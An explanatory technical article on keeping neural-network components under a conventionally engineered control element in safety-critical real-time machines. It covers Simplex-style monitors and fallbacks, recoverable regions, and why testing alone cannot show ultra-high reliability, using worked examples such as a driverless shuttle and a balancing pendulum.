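# Separating the Control Element from the AI System in Safety-Critical Real-Time Architectures

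## What is an external control element?

An external control element is conventionally engineered software or hardware that supplies an AI component with data, starts it, waits a limited time for its result and then determines what the machine does with that result. The AI component is a learned model together with the software that runs it. Usually the model is a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on examples and not from rules that a programmer wrote down. "External" means outside the AI component. The control element is still part of the machine, and may share a chip with the network. (This is an engineer's boundary; a legal definition of an "AI system" may draw the line elsewhere.)

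External control elements are used in machines that can hurt people or wreck equipment and that must respond to the physical world within fixed times. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the typical autonomous machine as a group of sensors, decision and control logic, communications, and actuators such as motors, valves or brakes. A designer can use machine learning for only part of the decision logic. The network can perform one narrow task, such as detecting whether something is standing in the road, while ordinary code runs the rest.

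The control element does three things. It sequences data by determining which measurements reach the AI component, in what order and when. It activates the AI component. It also integrates the results, either by turning the AI component's output into a command for the actuators or by discarding that output and using something else.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) shows all three in a small laboratory system. The controller has to keep a pendulum upright, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. Every 4 milliseconds, a program called Control reads the angle sensors and passes the pendulum's state to a neural network. It then computes the command of a simple backup controller, reads the network's command and sends one of the two to the motor. The network runs under Linux and has no direct access to any device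 in the loop.

Activation can be indirect. A program on the Linux side keeps checking a mailbox and runs the network whenever it finds a new measurement there, so delivering the data starts the computation, and the Control program never calls the network. Two or more programs can also share the jobs. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) describes a miniature car in which software on a desktop computer runs the driving network ten times a second on the most recent camera frame, while a microcontroller on the car regulates the wheels 100 times a second using the latest command it has.

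### One control cycle in a driverless shuttle

Suppose a driverless shuttle carries passengers around a campus at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). A camera faces forward, and a neural network reports whether there is an obstacle in the lane and how far away it is. The shuttle and its numbers are invented. Its control element repeats the following sequence every 100 milliseconds:

1. At 0 ms it reads the wheel speed, the brake pressure and a new camera frame.
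2. By 5 ms it has put a time stamp and a serial number on the frame and copied the frame to memory that the network can read.
3. It starts inference, the computation by which a trained network turns an input into an output.
4. It waits until the result arrives or until 80 ms have passed, whichever comes first.
5. It checks the result.
6. It commands the brakes before the cycle ends at 100 ms.

Suppose the network reports an obstacle 14 metres ahead. The control element first checks the report, mostly with arithmetic. The serial number must match the frame sent out in this cycle, the distance must lie within the camera's range, and it should fit the previous report. The shuttle covers half a metre per cycle, so a stationary obstacle that was 14.5 metres away should now be about 14 metres away. If the report passes, the control element uses the time stamp to correct for the shuttle's movement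 since the camera took the picture. About 90 ms have passed, so the obstacle is now some 13.5 metres away. To stop 4 metres short of it, the shuttle has to slow down at about 1.3 metres per second squared, and the control element sends that figure to the brakes.

The designer must decide in advance what happens if no result has arrived by 80 ms. In this shuttle, the control element reuses the last accepted report for at most two cycles, placing the obstacle half a metre closer in it each time. At a third miss in a row, it brakes to a stop. If the missing result arrives 30 ms into the next cycle, its serial number shows that it describes an old frame, and the control element discards it.

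The miniature car works in much the same way. Its microcontroller keeps applying the latest command, and a watchdog (a timer that acts unless something keeps resetting it) sets the speed to zero after 500 ms without a new one. Over twelve autonomous sessions, Couto and colleagues recorded a longest gap between frames of 1.04 seconds, during which the watchdog triggered and the car coasted until frames resumed. The car was driving at 0.15 metres per second, so it would travel 7.5 centimetres in the 500 ms before the watchdog acted. The shuttle would travel 2.5 metres in that time, so a waiting time that works on one machine may not work on another.

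The shuttle's network only outputs a description of the scene, and ordinary code calculates the braking. In the pendulum and the miniature car, the network itself produces the motor or steering command. The control element has the same three jobs in both cases, but it has less to add when the network already produces a command.

### Five roles that are easy to confuse

The control element keeps the cycle running. A safety monitor checks the machine's state or the AI's output and determines whether the AI may stay in command. In the shuttle, the monitor performs step 5. A fallback controller is a simpler controller, assured by conventional methods, that takes over when the monitor rejects the AI's output. The shuttle's routine for braking to a stop is one.

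An independent safety function is a protective function that works without the control system it protects against. The shuttle might have a bumper strip whose contacts cut the drive power and release spring-loaded brakes, with none of the control element's software in between. It would still work if the control element had crashed. Finally there is the human supervisor, perhaps a remote operator who watches the video and can stop the vehicle. (Engineers use "controllability" in several senses, and a person with a stop button satisfies only some of them.)

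Much of the confusion is between the monitor and the independent safety function, since both step in when something goes wrong. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) distinguishes them using a plant that has a dedicated safety function, like the reactor trip system in a nuclear power plant, along with an AI controller, the old control logic as a fallback, and a monitor that picks one of the two for each coming cycle. The monitor in this design protects reliability. Without it, a misbehaving AI would keep triggering the safety function and the plant would stop more often than necessary, but nobody would be in more danger. If the plant had no dedicated safety function, the monitor and the old control logic would have to keep people safe by themselves, so the same monitor code would need much stronger evidence that it works correctly.

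The control element, the monitor and the fallback controller commonly share one piece of trusted software, or at least one protected part of a computer. In the pendulum, the fallback is a short calculation inside the Control program, and the monitor is a neighbouring program that runs twice as often. In F3269, its practice for unmanned aircraft, the standards body ASTM (2021) lists an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function as separate components. The recovery function takes over when the monitor disengages the "complex function", which may be an AI component. Such designs are generally called runtime assurance. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) use "simplex architecture" for those in which a trusted controller takes over once an untrusted one has violated a safety property.

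An independent safety function cannot join this bundle without ceasing to be independent. The two built systems divide the roles as follows.

| Role | Pendulum of Nesti and colleagues | Miniature car of Couto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control element | Control program, every 4 ms | Desktop software runs the network; the car's microcontroller drives the wheels |
| Safety monitor | Separate program, every 2 ms, beside the Control program | 500 ms watchdog on the microcontroller |
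| Fallback controller | Simple balancing law inside the Control program | Setting the speed to zero |
| Independent safety function | None | None; the watchdog and a low-battery cutoff both depend on the microcontroller |
| Human supervisor | None in the loop; a web page displays the system's status | Operator with a gamepad |

The operator of the miniature car can stop it unconditionally with a brake button. The network drives only while the operator holds down one trigger. Another control lets the operator steer directly, and the car stops if the operator releases all the controls.

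### Timing terms

*Real Time Concepts and Terms*, a set of Florida State University course notes, warns that different authors use words such as "deadline" and "jitter" to mean different things, so it helps to define these terms for the shuttle.

A control cycle is one pass from reading the sensors to commanding the actuators. Its period is the time between the starts of consecutive passes, here 100 ms. The deadline is the latest time in the cycle at which the control element can still use a result, here 80 ms. Davis, in *Burns Standard Notation for real time scheduling*, counts a relative deadline from the moment a task is released to run, so the shuttle's network, which starts at 5 ms, has a relative deadline of 75 ms. Jitter is variation in timing from one cycle to the next. Davis defines release jitter as the longest delay between a job's notional arrival and the moment it is ready to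 run.

Worst-case execution time, as Davis and many others use the term, is an upper bound on how long a computation can take. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, reserves the term for the true longest time and calls the figure above it an upper bound. The paper explains that a program usually has too many possible inputs and processor states to test them all, so the longest measured time will generally fall short of the true worst case. This difference matters a great deal for safety, because to guarantee a deadline, an engineer needs a bound that can never be too low. Wilhelm and colleagues nonetheless found that measurement was the common method in most parts of industry.

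In the pendulum system, the slowest of 10,000 sampled round trips from the Control program to the network and back took 3,976 microseconds, only 24 microseconds less than the 4,000-microsecond period. Every sample met the deadline, but this figure is only the longest delay observed in 40 seconds of balancing. The design does not rely on it alone, because the monitor also checks whether fresh messages are arriving from the Linux side.

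A deadline is hard if a single miss counts as a system failure, and soft if an occasional miss only makes the system perform worse. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025) describes a system with a very hard deadline. The neural network is the controller and runs inside the real-time core of an industrial control system. Each cycle lasts 250 microseconds and one overrun causes a fault, so the time limit caps the size of the network.

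With an external control element, the two parts can have different deadlines. In Couto and colleagues' design, the camera, the Wi-Fi link and the network can all stall, but the wheel loop, which runs 100 times a second, must never miss a deadline. Across 528 frames, the delay from camera to motor varied enough to justify this, with a median of 59.5 ms and a maximum of 308.1 ms. Inference took a median of 2.5 ms, and the radio link back to the car had the longest delays. The wheel loop used 1% of its processor's time.

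### Safety terms

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a shuttle rolling with its brakes off towards a pedestrian. The National Academies describe a process in which engineers identify the hazards, then judge how likely and serious each one is, and then choose safeguards.

A safe state is a condition in which the machine causes no unacceptable harm. For the miniature car, that is standing still. For the shuttle, it is standing still in a suitable place, since stopping on a level crossing is also hazardous. A fail-safe system goes to its safe state when it detects a fault. Winther and Fredriksen give the example of railway signalling, which sets the signals to "stop". A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, perhaps less well, and designers need one wherever stopping is dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in flight. The pendulum also has to keep working, although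 its failure would be harmless. Its safety requirement is to keep the rod upright, and the rod would fall if the motor were cut, so the fallback controller has to continue balancing it.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets its safety requirements, based on evidence that other people can examine. Engineers can present it as a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim with evidence and reasoning. Testing contributes, but Winther and Fredriksen maintain that it is not enough on its own for safety-critical software, and that engineers also need some knowledge of the software's inner workings or control over them. This is fairly easy to get for the shuttle's stopping routine but much harder for the network that finds the obstacles.

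### Functional, logical and physical separation

People who call an AI component "separate" may mean any of three things.

Functional separation means that the control element and the AI component have different jobs. In the shuttle, the network reports obstacles, and other code commands the brakes. This division does not determine where the code runs. Both could be parts of one program, and then a memory error in the network's software could crash the braking code too.

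Logical separation means running isolated software on shared hardware. The two halves of the pendulum system run on one chip under a hypervisor, which is software that divides a computer into virtual machines and controls what each can access. Linux and the network get three virtual processors and 2 GB of memory. The control element, the monitor and the fallback get one virtual processor and 256 MB, along with sole access to the sensors and the motor. A crash on the Linux side should therefore leave the balancing code running, but a failed power supply would stop both.

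Physical separation means using different hardware, which has long been common practice in industry. *Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)* (2017) observed that manufacturers still tended to put functions of different criticality on separate units, even though multi-core processors were widespread, and offered a hypervisor as the alternative. Separate units take up more space, add weight and use more power, but they share fewer resources. Couto and colleagues point out that on a single chip, the camera stream would compete with the control traffic for one radio, one memory and one power rail.

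None of the three guarantees the others. The miniature car has plenty of physical separation, with one microcontroller for the camera, another for the wheels and a desktop computer for the network. But the wheel controller's safety mechanisms respond only to missing commands and low battery voltage, so they would not block a steering command that arrives on time and points the car at a wall. The operator's gamepad also connects through the desktop computer that runs the network. If that computer froze, the brake button would stop working and the car would depend on its 500 ms watchdog to stop.

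## Why keep the control element outside the AI system?

Designers keep the control element outside the AI component mainly because testing alone cannot show that a complex AI component fails rarely enough for lives to depend on it. If a small conventional element can keep the machine safe when the network is wrong, designers no longer need such strong evidence that the network is reliable. The drawbacks are that somebody has to build and check a second piece of software, and that the machine will sometimes discard a correct output from the network.

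### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The official figure excludes software faults. Such a strict target is reasonable because a critical system that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

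Suppose a component fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli derive this model from the way real-time software runs. If a program receives K inputs per hour and has the same small probability p of failing on each, its failure rate λ is K × p. Its probability of running for T hours without a failure is very close to e^(−λT).

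Engineers who test the component for T hours and see no failures would like to conclude that its true failure rate is below λ. For 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a component with a failure rate of exactly λ would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy on test | With 1,000 copies on test |
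|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 3 × 10⁴ | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 340 years |

If the system fails once during the test, the required test time rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ, where λ is the target failure rate. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives about 115,000 years. This is roughly 10⁹ hours, or 1/λ, and does not include the factor of three for confidence.

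These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the test conditions match the conditions of use and the failure rate stays constant. A driverless shuttle that passes a summer of testing may fail far more often in snow. Butler and Finelli point out that a varying failure rate would require even more testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer updates a prior belief about the software on the evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that the software will run for another 1,000 failure-free hours. This observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to give even odds of a billion more. A shorter test is enough only for an observer who already had good reason to believe that the software was extremely reliable.

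Faster-than-real-time testing helps when a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can try each input in 0.1 seconds, the expected test time for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours falls to 1.32 years. At ten inputs a second, the rate at which the shuttle's network receives frames, the same calculation gives more than a million years. A manufacturer could run thousands of simulators in parallel, but it would need evidence that the simulated frames resemble real ones and a dependable way to mark every answer right or wrong.

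Repairing faults as testing reveals them brings diminishing gains in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini analyse test data from a command and control system whose programmers repaired the software after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones take a long time to find because they rarely cause failures. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply count failure-free hours from before the repair as evidence that the repaired software is reliable. This is a problem for neural networks because retraining can change all of a network's weights at once.

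Engineers have never been able to test other complex software to 10⁻⁹ either, and they make up some of the difference with simple designs, careful analysis and a good track record. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a track record provides much evidence here. If all ten products of a development method have succeeded, and nobody had any prior opinion of the method, the probability that the eleventh will succeed is only 11/12, or about 92%. Simplicity and analysis can provide stronger evidence, but a large neural network is not simple, and an engineer can't predict from its weights what it will do with an unfamiliar image.

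### Safe AI and safe use of AI

This leaves the designer to choose between what Winther and Fredriksen call "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". Safe AI means that the AI component itself has to meet the safety requirement. Safe use of AI means that the whole machine has to meet it, and other parts can make up for the AI's mistakes.

Winther and Fredriksen illustrate the difference with a car that uses cameras and a neural network to model its surroundings. Adaptive cruise control can use this model without becoming safety-critical, because a separate collision avoidance function brakes if the car gets too close to the one ahead. Collision avoidance is a safety function, so a neural network in that role would need much stronger evidence of its safety. They suggest using radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and simple rules instead. For lane keeping, they suggest a cable in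 the road that sensors on the car can follow. This is less convincing, since every road would need a cable. They acknowledge that AI may be the only realistic option for autonomous driving.

The paper's main argument concerns engineers who add AI to an existing control system. In its first example, a plant has an independent safety function, and a monitor gives each control cycle either to the AI or to the old control logic. The monitor chooses based on the state of the plant, not the AI's output. If the AI lets the temperature drift upwards, the old logic should take over before the temperature triggers the safety function. If the old logic also fails, the safety function shuts the plant down, as it would have before the upgrade.

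Engineers have to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function, for example by corrupting the signal on a shared sensor line. They don't have to show that the AI itself is safe. Because the safety argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the AI, Winther and Fredriksen conclude that the AI could even keep learning while it runs the plant.

They class any extra shutdowns as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. This is only approximately right, because every safety function has some probability of failing on demand, that is, when the plant needs it. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 demands, and the old control logic produced one demand a year. That would mean one accident every 10,000 years on average. If the AI produced a demand every week, the same safety function would allow an accident about every 190 years. The monitor and the old logic therefore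 contribute to safety even in this plant by keeping demands rare, and the safety argument needs an upper limit on how often demands occur.

If the plant has no independent safety function, the engineers have to support three claims about the monitor and the old logic:

1. The monitor detects when the plant leaves its defined bounds, and gives control to the old logic before the plant becomes unsafe.
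2. The old logic can keep the plant out of an unsafe state once it has control.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old logic fail at this.

Even if the old logic has run the plant for 20 years without an accident, that record is weak evidence that it can do its new job. During those years it was always in control and could correct small deviations early. After the upgrade it takes over only when the plant is already close to unsafe conditions, perhaps in a state it never reached while the old logic was in control. Engineers therefore have to analyse or test the logic from those states. Showing non-interference is more familiar, since engineers regularly have to do it for conventional safety functions, though shared causes of failure can still undermine it.

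This design is viable only if the plant changes state slowly enough for the monitor to intervene in time. For example, suppose a water tank 2 metres deep must not overflow. The level rises by at most 1 centimetre per second, the monitor reads it once a second, and the inlet valve takes 10 seconds to close. In the worst case, the water rises for 11 seconds after crossing the monitor's limit, which adds 11 centimetres. The monitor can therefore leave the AI in command up to a level of 185 centimetres, with 4 centimetres to spare.

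With a narrower tank that fills at 20 centimetres per second, the same 11 seconds would add 220 centimetres. This could overflow the tank even if the monitor intervened while the tank was empty, so the AI couldn't safely have control at any fill level. The engineers would need a faster valve, a slower pump or an independent safety function such as an overflow pipe. Improving the AI wouldn't help, because the calculation doesn't depend on how well the AI behaves.

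### What a simple second channel adds

A simple second channel can also support reliability figures that testing alone could not. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) developed the argument from a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor by itself.

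The chance that both channels fail together is the product of their individual failure probabilities only if they fail independently. In that case, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million. But complex programs tend not to fail independently, because some inputs are difficult for all of them. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two neural networks that look for pedestrians might likewise both fail in fog, even if different companies trained them.

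Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking instead how likely the simple channel is to contain any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. They call a channel with no such fault "perfect". Here p_A is the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect.

The argument then takes four steps:

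1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. If B is perfect it never fails, so a system failure requires B to be imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a permanent property of its design, not something that varies from one demand to the next. For given values of p_A and p_B, knowing that B is imperfect tells an engineer nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

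The system's probability of failure on demand is then at most p_A × p_B. If A fails with probability 10⁻³ and B is imperfect with probability 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵.

The evidence for this is much easier to get than a direct demonstration. By the same arithmetic as before, with demands in place of hours, about 3,000 representative demands without a failure would support 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. Demonstrating 10⁻⁵ by testing the whole system would take about 300,000. For channel B, engineers would rely on proof, analysis and testing of a small design. One critical failure in those tests would disprove the claim of perfection, and they would have to replace the channel.

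The bound depends on demanding assumptions. Either channel must be able to bring the machine to a safe state alone, and the two must share very little machinery. "Perfect" has to mean free of critical failures in the real world, so a proof that B matches its specification is not enough if the specification is wrong. The model also leaves out random hardware failures, which engineers have to add separately. Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, either. If A fails in testing, an assessor might suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels, and the assessor's estimates of p_A and p_B would then no longer be independent.

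To cover such shared problems, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability of 10⁻⁵ that both channels fail from a common cause, which brings the total in their example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. This term matters more when the channels are better. If p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. They admit that nobody had experience in assigning a probability of imperfection, so the 10⁻² in the example is a deliberately cautious judgement rather than a measurement. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

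Some AI systems fit this result well. In the shuttle, channel A could be the obstacle network and channel B could be a lidar with a fixed distance threshold. Either could apply the brakes on its own. This would make unnecessary stops more common, and a sudden stop in traffic has its own risks.

The bound does not carry over directly to a machine like the laboratory pendulum, where the neural network commands the motor until a monitor removes the network from control. Littlewood and Rushby analyse such monitored designs separately. A monitor's alarm turns a malfunction into a loss of function, so another part of the machine has to take over that function, or the machine has to do without it.

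The monitor also has to check the right thing and have the authority to act. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flamed out over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was generating correct commands but could not put them on the data bus, so they never reached the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitors should check properties that bear directly on the safety of the whole system, such as whether there is fuel in the tank that feeds an engine, rather than whether each component meets its own specification.

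### Replacing the model and finding faults

Separation also makes the AI system easier to update. Developers often retrain neural networks to add new data or correct errors. If the safety argument depends on the monitor, the fallback controller and the interface, most of that argument still holds for the new network. Engineers don't have to repeat the analysis of the fallback controller, but they still need to check that the new version runs on the same hardware, produces outputs in the same format and does not trigger the fallback more often than the old one.

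How much work this separation saves depends on which of the network's errors the rest of the machine can catch. Suppose that a lidar stops the shuttle for anything solid within its stopping distance. If a retrained network misses more obstacles, the shuttle will brake hard more often and the ride will be less comfortable, but the safety argument based on the lidar still holds. Without the lidar, the control element can check that a report is recent and plausible, but it can't detect an obstacle that the network has missed. Engineers would then have to re-examine the safety argument after every retraining, even though the network and the control element are separate programs.

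Separating the two also makes faults easier to locate. Suppose the shuttle brakes too late, and its control element has recorded each frame, the network's report, the report's arrival time and the brake command. A report that arrived after the deadline points to a timing problem, which can happen because inference time varies. If the report arrived on time but placed a nearby obstacle 30 metres away, the engineers should look at the network or the camera. If the distance was right but the brake command was too weak, the error is in ordinary code that a programmer can read and correct. If a single network turned images directly into brake commands, the engineers would have only the image and the command to work from.

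### Assuring the AI itself

The argument for safe AI starts with machines in which no simple element can recognise the danger. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives the example of an automated emergency brake that uses machine learning to sense its surroundings. The brake has to act faster than a person could, so a human driver can't serve as the fallback. It also has to avoid braking unnecessarily, which could also cause a crash. Here the safety function itself depends on a learned model, even with a conventional control element around that model.

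Rueß and Burton argue more generally that traditional safety engineering assumes a responsible person who can take over, deterministic behaviour that engineers can test, well-defined operating conditions and a complete specification, and that AI systems often don't satisfy these assumptions. For example, nobody can write down in advance what a car should do in every situation it might meet on a public road. Rueß and Burton distinguish this difficulty from the weaknesses of particular techniques such as neural networks. A designer who replaced a neural network with hand-written rules would still have to specify what counts as a pedestrian.

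Bloomfield and Rushby place the two strategies at the ends of a spectrum. At the "dependability" end, designers try to minimise their trust in AI components and surround them with simpler parts that engineers can assure by conventional methods. At the "trustworthiness" end, they try to justify trust in the AI component itself. Many designs need some of both. A conventional guard can check that a planned path stays a safe distance from every object on a map of the surroundings, but if a neural network produced the map, the guard also depends on that network.

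One way to build trust in the component is learning assurance, the collection of evidence about how developers specified, trained and tested a model. Winther and Fredriksen point to AMLAS, a six-stage method by Hawkins and colleagues that produces a structured safety argument for a machine-learning component. Its developers have applied it to a satellite system that detects wildfires. Such evidence can show, for example, that the training data included night-time images or that the developers tested the model on data it had not seen. Collecting it can uncover serious mistakes, but does not remove the limits on what testing can demonstrate.

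Formal verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. Many neural networks consist of units that either pass on a weighted sum of their inputs or output zero. Once a verification program fixes which units pass on their sums, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, which makes proofs feasible for some small networks, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

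In 2025, Winther and Fredriksen judged that formal verification of deep neural networks with many parameters was not yet practical. The "Guaranteed Safe AI" research programme seeks mathematical guarantees about the behaviour of AI systems, but Bloomfield and Rushby call it speculative.

Faster verification programs would not solve the whole problem, because a proof needs a precise property to prove. For a network that controls a valve, engineers might prove that it never opens the valve when the pressure reading is above a limit. No comparable formula defines which images contain a pedestrian. Engineers can try to prove that small changes to a particular image won't change the network's answer, but if the network has overlooked a pedestrian in that image, the proof only shows that it will also overlook the pedestrian in slightly changed versions. Littlewood and Strigini made a related point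 about conventional software in 1993, that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment rather than to the product in the real world.

In a 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby observe that as systems include more AI components, attention tends to shift from using AI safely to making the AI itself safe. They argue that this is the opposite of what is needed. Winther and Fredriksen also recommend that designers start with the architecture and minimize the need to trust the AI before trying to assure it.

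The shuttle shows the limits of an external control element. A lidar and a few lines of code can stop it for a parked van without the network, though they might also stop it for a drifting plastic bag. They can't detect that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. If the shuttle needs to slow down before the child moves, the designer can rely on the network, which requires evidence about the network itself, or make the shuttle drive slowly past every pavement.

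## How is the AI's output accepted or rejected?

Some outputs are easy to check. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a fast sorting program that nobody can verify, paired with a slow one that engineers have proved correct. A small trusted routine lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items, then reads through the result once to confirm the order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the list always comes out sorted, however many errors the fast program contains.

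Motor and brake commands rarely allow such a check, because nobody has a correct answer to compare them with. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of machines that combine learned models with physical action, points out that the same command can have different consequences in different states. Accelerating at 2 m/s² is harmless on an empty road and dangerous 13 metres from a parked van. Sha proposed checking the state that a command would lead to. If a simple trusted controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the control element can carry out the command even if its quality is unknown.

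### The Simplex architecture

Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. It pairs an untrusted controller that performs well with a fallback controller, and switching logic selects which one controls the machine. Later papers use various names for the two controllers. Yang, Islam and colleagues call them "advanced" and "baseline" in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. Sha's 2001 paper on Simplex, as Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, has a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance subsystem.

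Simplex was originally meant to make upgrades safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve the yield and quality of its product. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control software had stopped the whole process. With Simplex, the factory could have tried the new software while a proven controller was ready to take over. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a machine that deposits thin films during semiconductor manufacturing. A neural network fits the untrusted role well, although these papers were not about neural networks.

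The untrusted controller must not be able to interfere with the trusted parts. In the 1995 design, a trusted "safety unit" handles all communication between the untrusted software and the rest of the system, which can include the sensors and motors. Sha also requires engineers to verify that the simple component runs on time and works correctly under every fault they assume could happen.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated the architecture on a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, and invited the audience to insert any bugs they liked into the control software. They report that these changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. Sha also gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions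 in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

### The recoverable region

That range of conditions is the recoverable region. Yang and colleagues define a state as recoverable if the fallback controller could take over there and keep the machine within its safety limits indefinitely. They set no time limit because the fallback may need a long time to overcome the machine's momentum. A car travelling at 10 m/s one metre from a wall is still in a safe state because it hasn't hit anything, but that state isn't recoverable.

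The recoverable region depends on the fallback controller, and a better fallback would have a larger one. Control theorists also use the term more broadly. *Properties of recoverable region and semi-global stabilization in recoverable region* (Stoorvogel, Saberi and Shi, 2004) defines it as the largest set of starting states from which some controller could bring the machine to rest at its target, given the limits on its motors and its movement. A safety monitor can't rely on that larger set unless its own fallback can recover the machine from every state in it.

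Working out the exact region is usually difficult, so engineers often settle for an ellipse (or, with more than two variables, an ellipsoid) that lies inside it. Suppose a cart runs on a track with a wall 1 metre to either side of the centre. Its state x consists of its position p, in metres from the centre, and its velocity v, in metres per second. The fallback controller accelerates the cart by −p − v, which pulls it towards the centre and slows it down. The engineers then proceed as follows:

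1. They look for a quantity V that measures how far the cart is from rest at the centre. Here V = 1.2p² + 0.8pv + 0.8v². In matrix notation this is xᵀPx, where P is a table of the coefficients.
2. They prove that V falls whenever the fallback is in command. For this cart, V changes at a rate of −0.8(p² + v²), which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre.
3. They scale P so that every state with xᵀPx < 1 respects the machine's limits. In this ellipse p never exceeds 1 metre, and the fallback never needs more than about 1.22 m/s². A motor that can deliver 1.5 m/s² is therefore strong enough.

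If the fallback takes over inside the ellipse, V is below 1 and can only fall, so the cart cannot reach a wall. V is called a Lyapunov function, and the monitor needs only a few multiplications to evaluate it. For a machine with linear equations and a linear fallback, standard software can find P by solving a set of linear matrix inequalities. Yang and colleagues describe this as the earliest way of computing the switching condition for Simplex, and say it is efficient but limited to such machines.

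The monitor has to calculate where the AI could take the machine before the next check, and switch if any of those states lies outside the region the proof covers. Checking only the current state is not enough. Suppose the cart is at 0.5 metres and moving towards the wall at 0.6 m/s. V is 0.83, so the cart is inside the ellipse. If the AI then accelerates the cart towards the wall at 1.5 m/s² for one control cycle of 0.1 seconds, the cart will be at 0.57 metres and moving at 0.75 m/s. V will be 1.18, so the proof will no longer cover the cart's state when the monitor runs again.

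A designer can also build this margin into the safe region. *Set-Based Adaptive Safety Control* (Akella, Anderson and Lovell, 2019) presents a safety system developed for a control course at Berkeley, where students' controllers sometimes drove a cart into the wall at full speed. The design shrinks the safe region so that a cart inside the smaller region will stay inside the larger one for at least one more time step.

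Yang and colleagues run two tests in every cycle. The first requires that the machine cannot pass through an unsafe state before the next check, and the second requires that every state it could be in at the next check is recoverable. Both tests are necessary because a machine could pass through an unsafe state and end in a recoverable one. They prove by induction that this keeps the machine safe. The machine starts in a recoverable state. If it is in a recoverable state at one check, then either the AI's output passes both tests and the machine will be in a recoverable state at the next check, or the fallback takes over from a state it can handle.

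An ellipse centred on a resting point doesn't suit every machine. Yang and colleagues consider, among other examples, a water tank whose pump switches on and off, so the water level never settles. For such cases they use a barrier certificate, a function that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and unable to go from zero or below to positive while the fallback is in command. The states where it is negative are recoverable. Their optimisation software can return wrong answers because of numerical errors, so they check each certificate with a separate program that searches for counterexamples.

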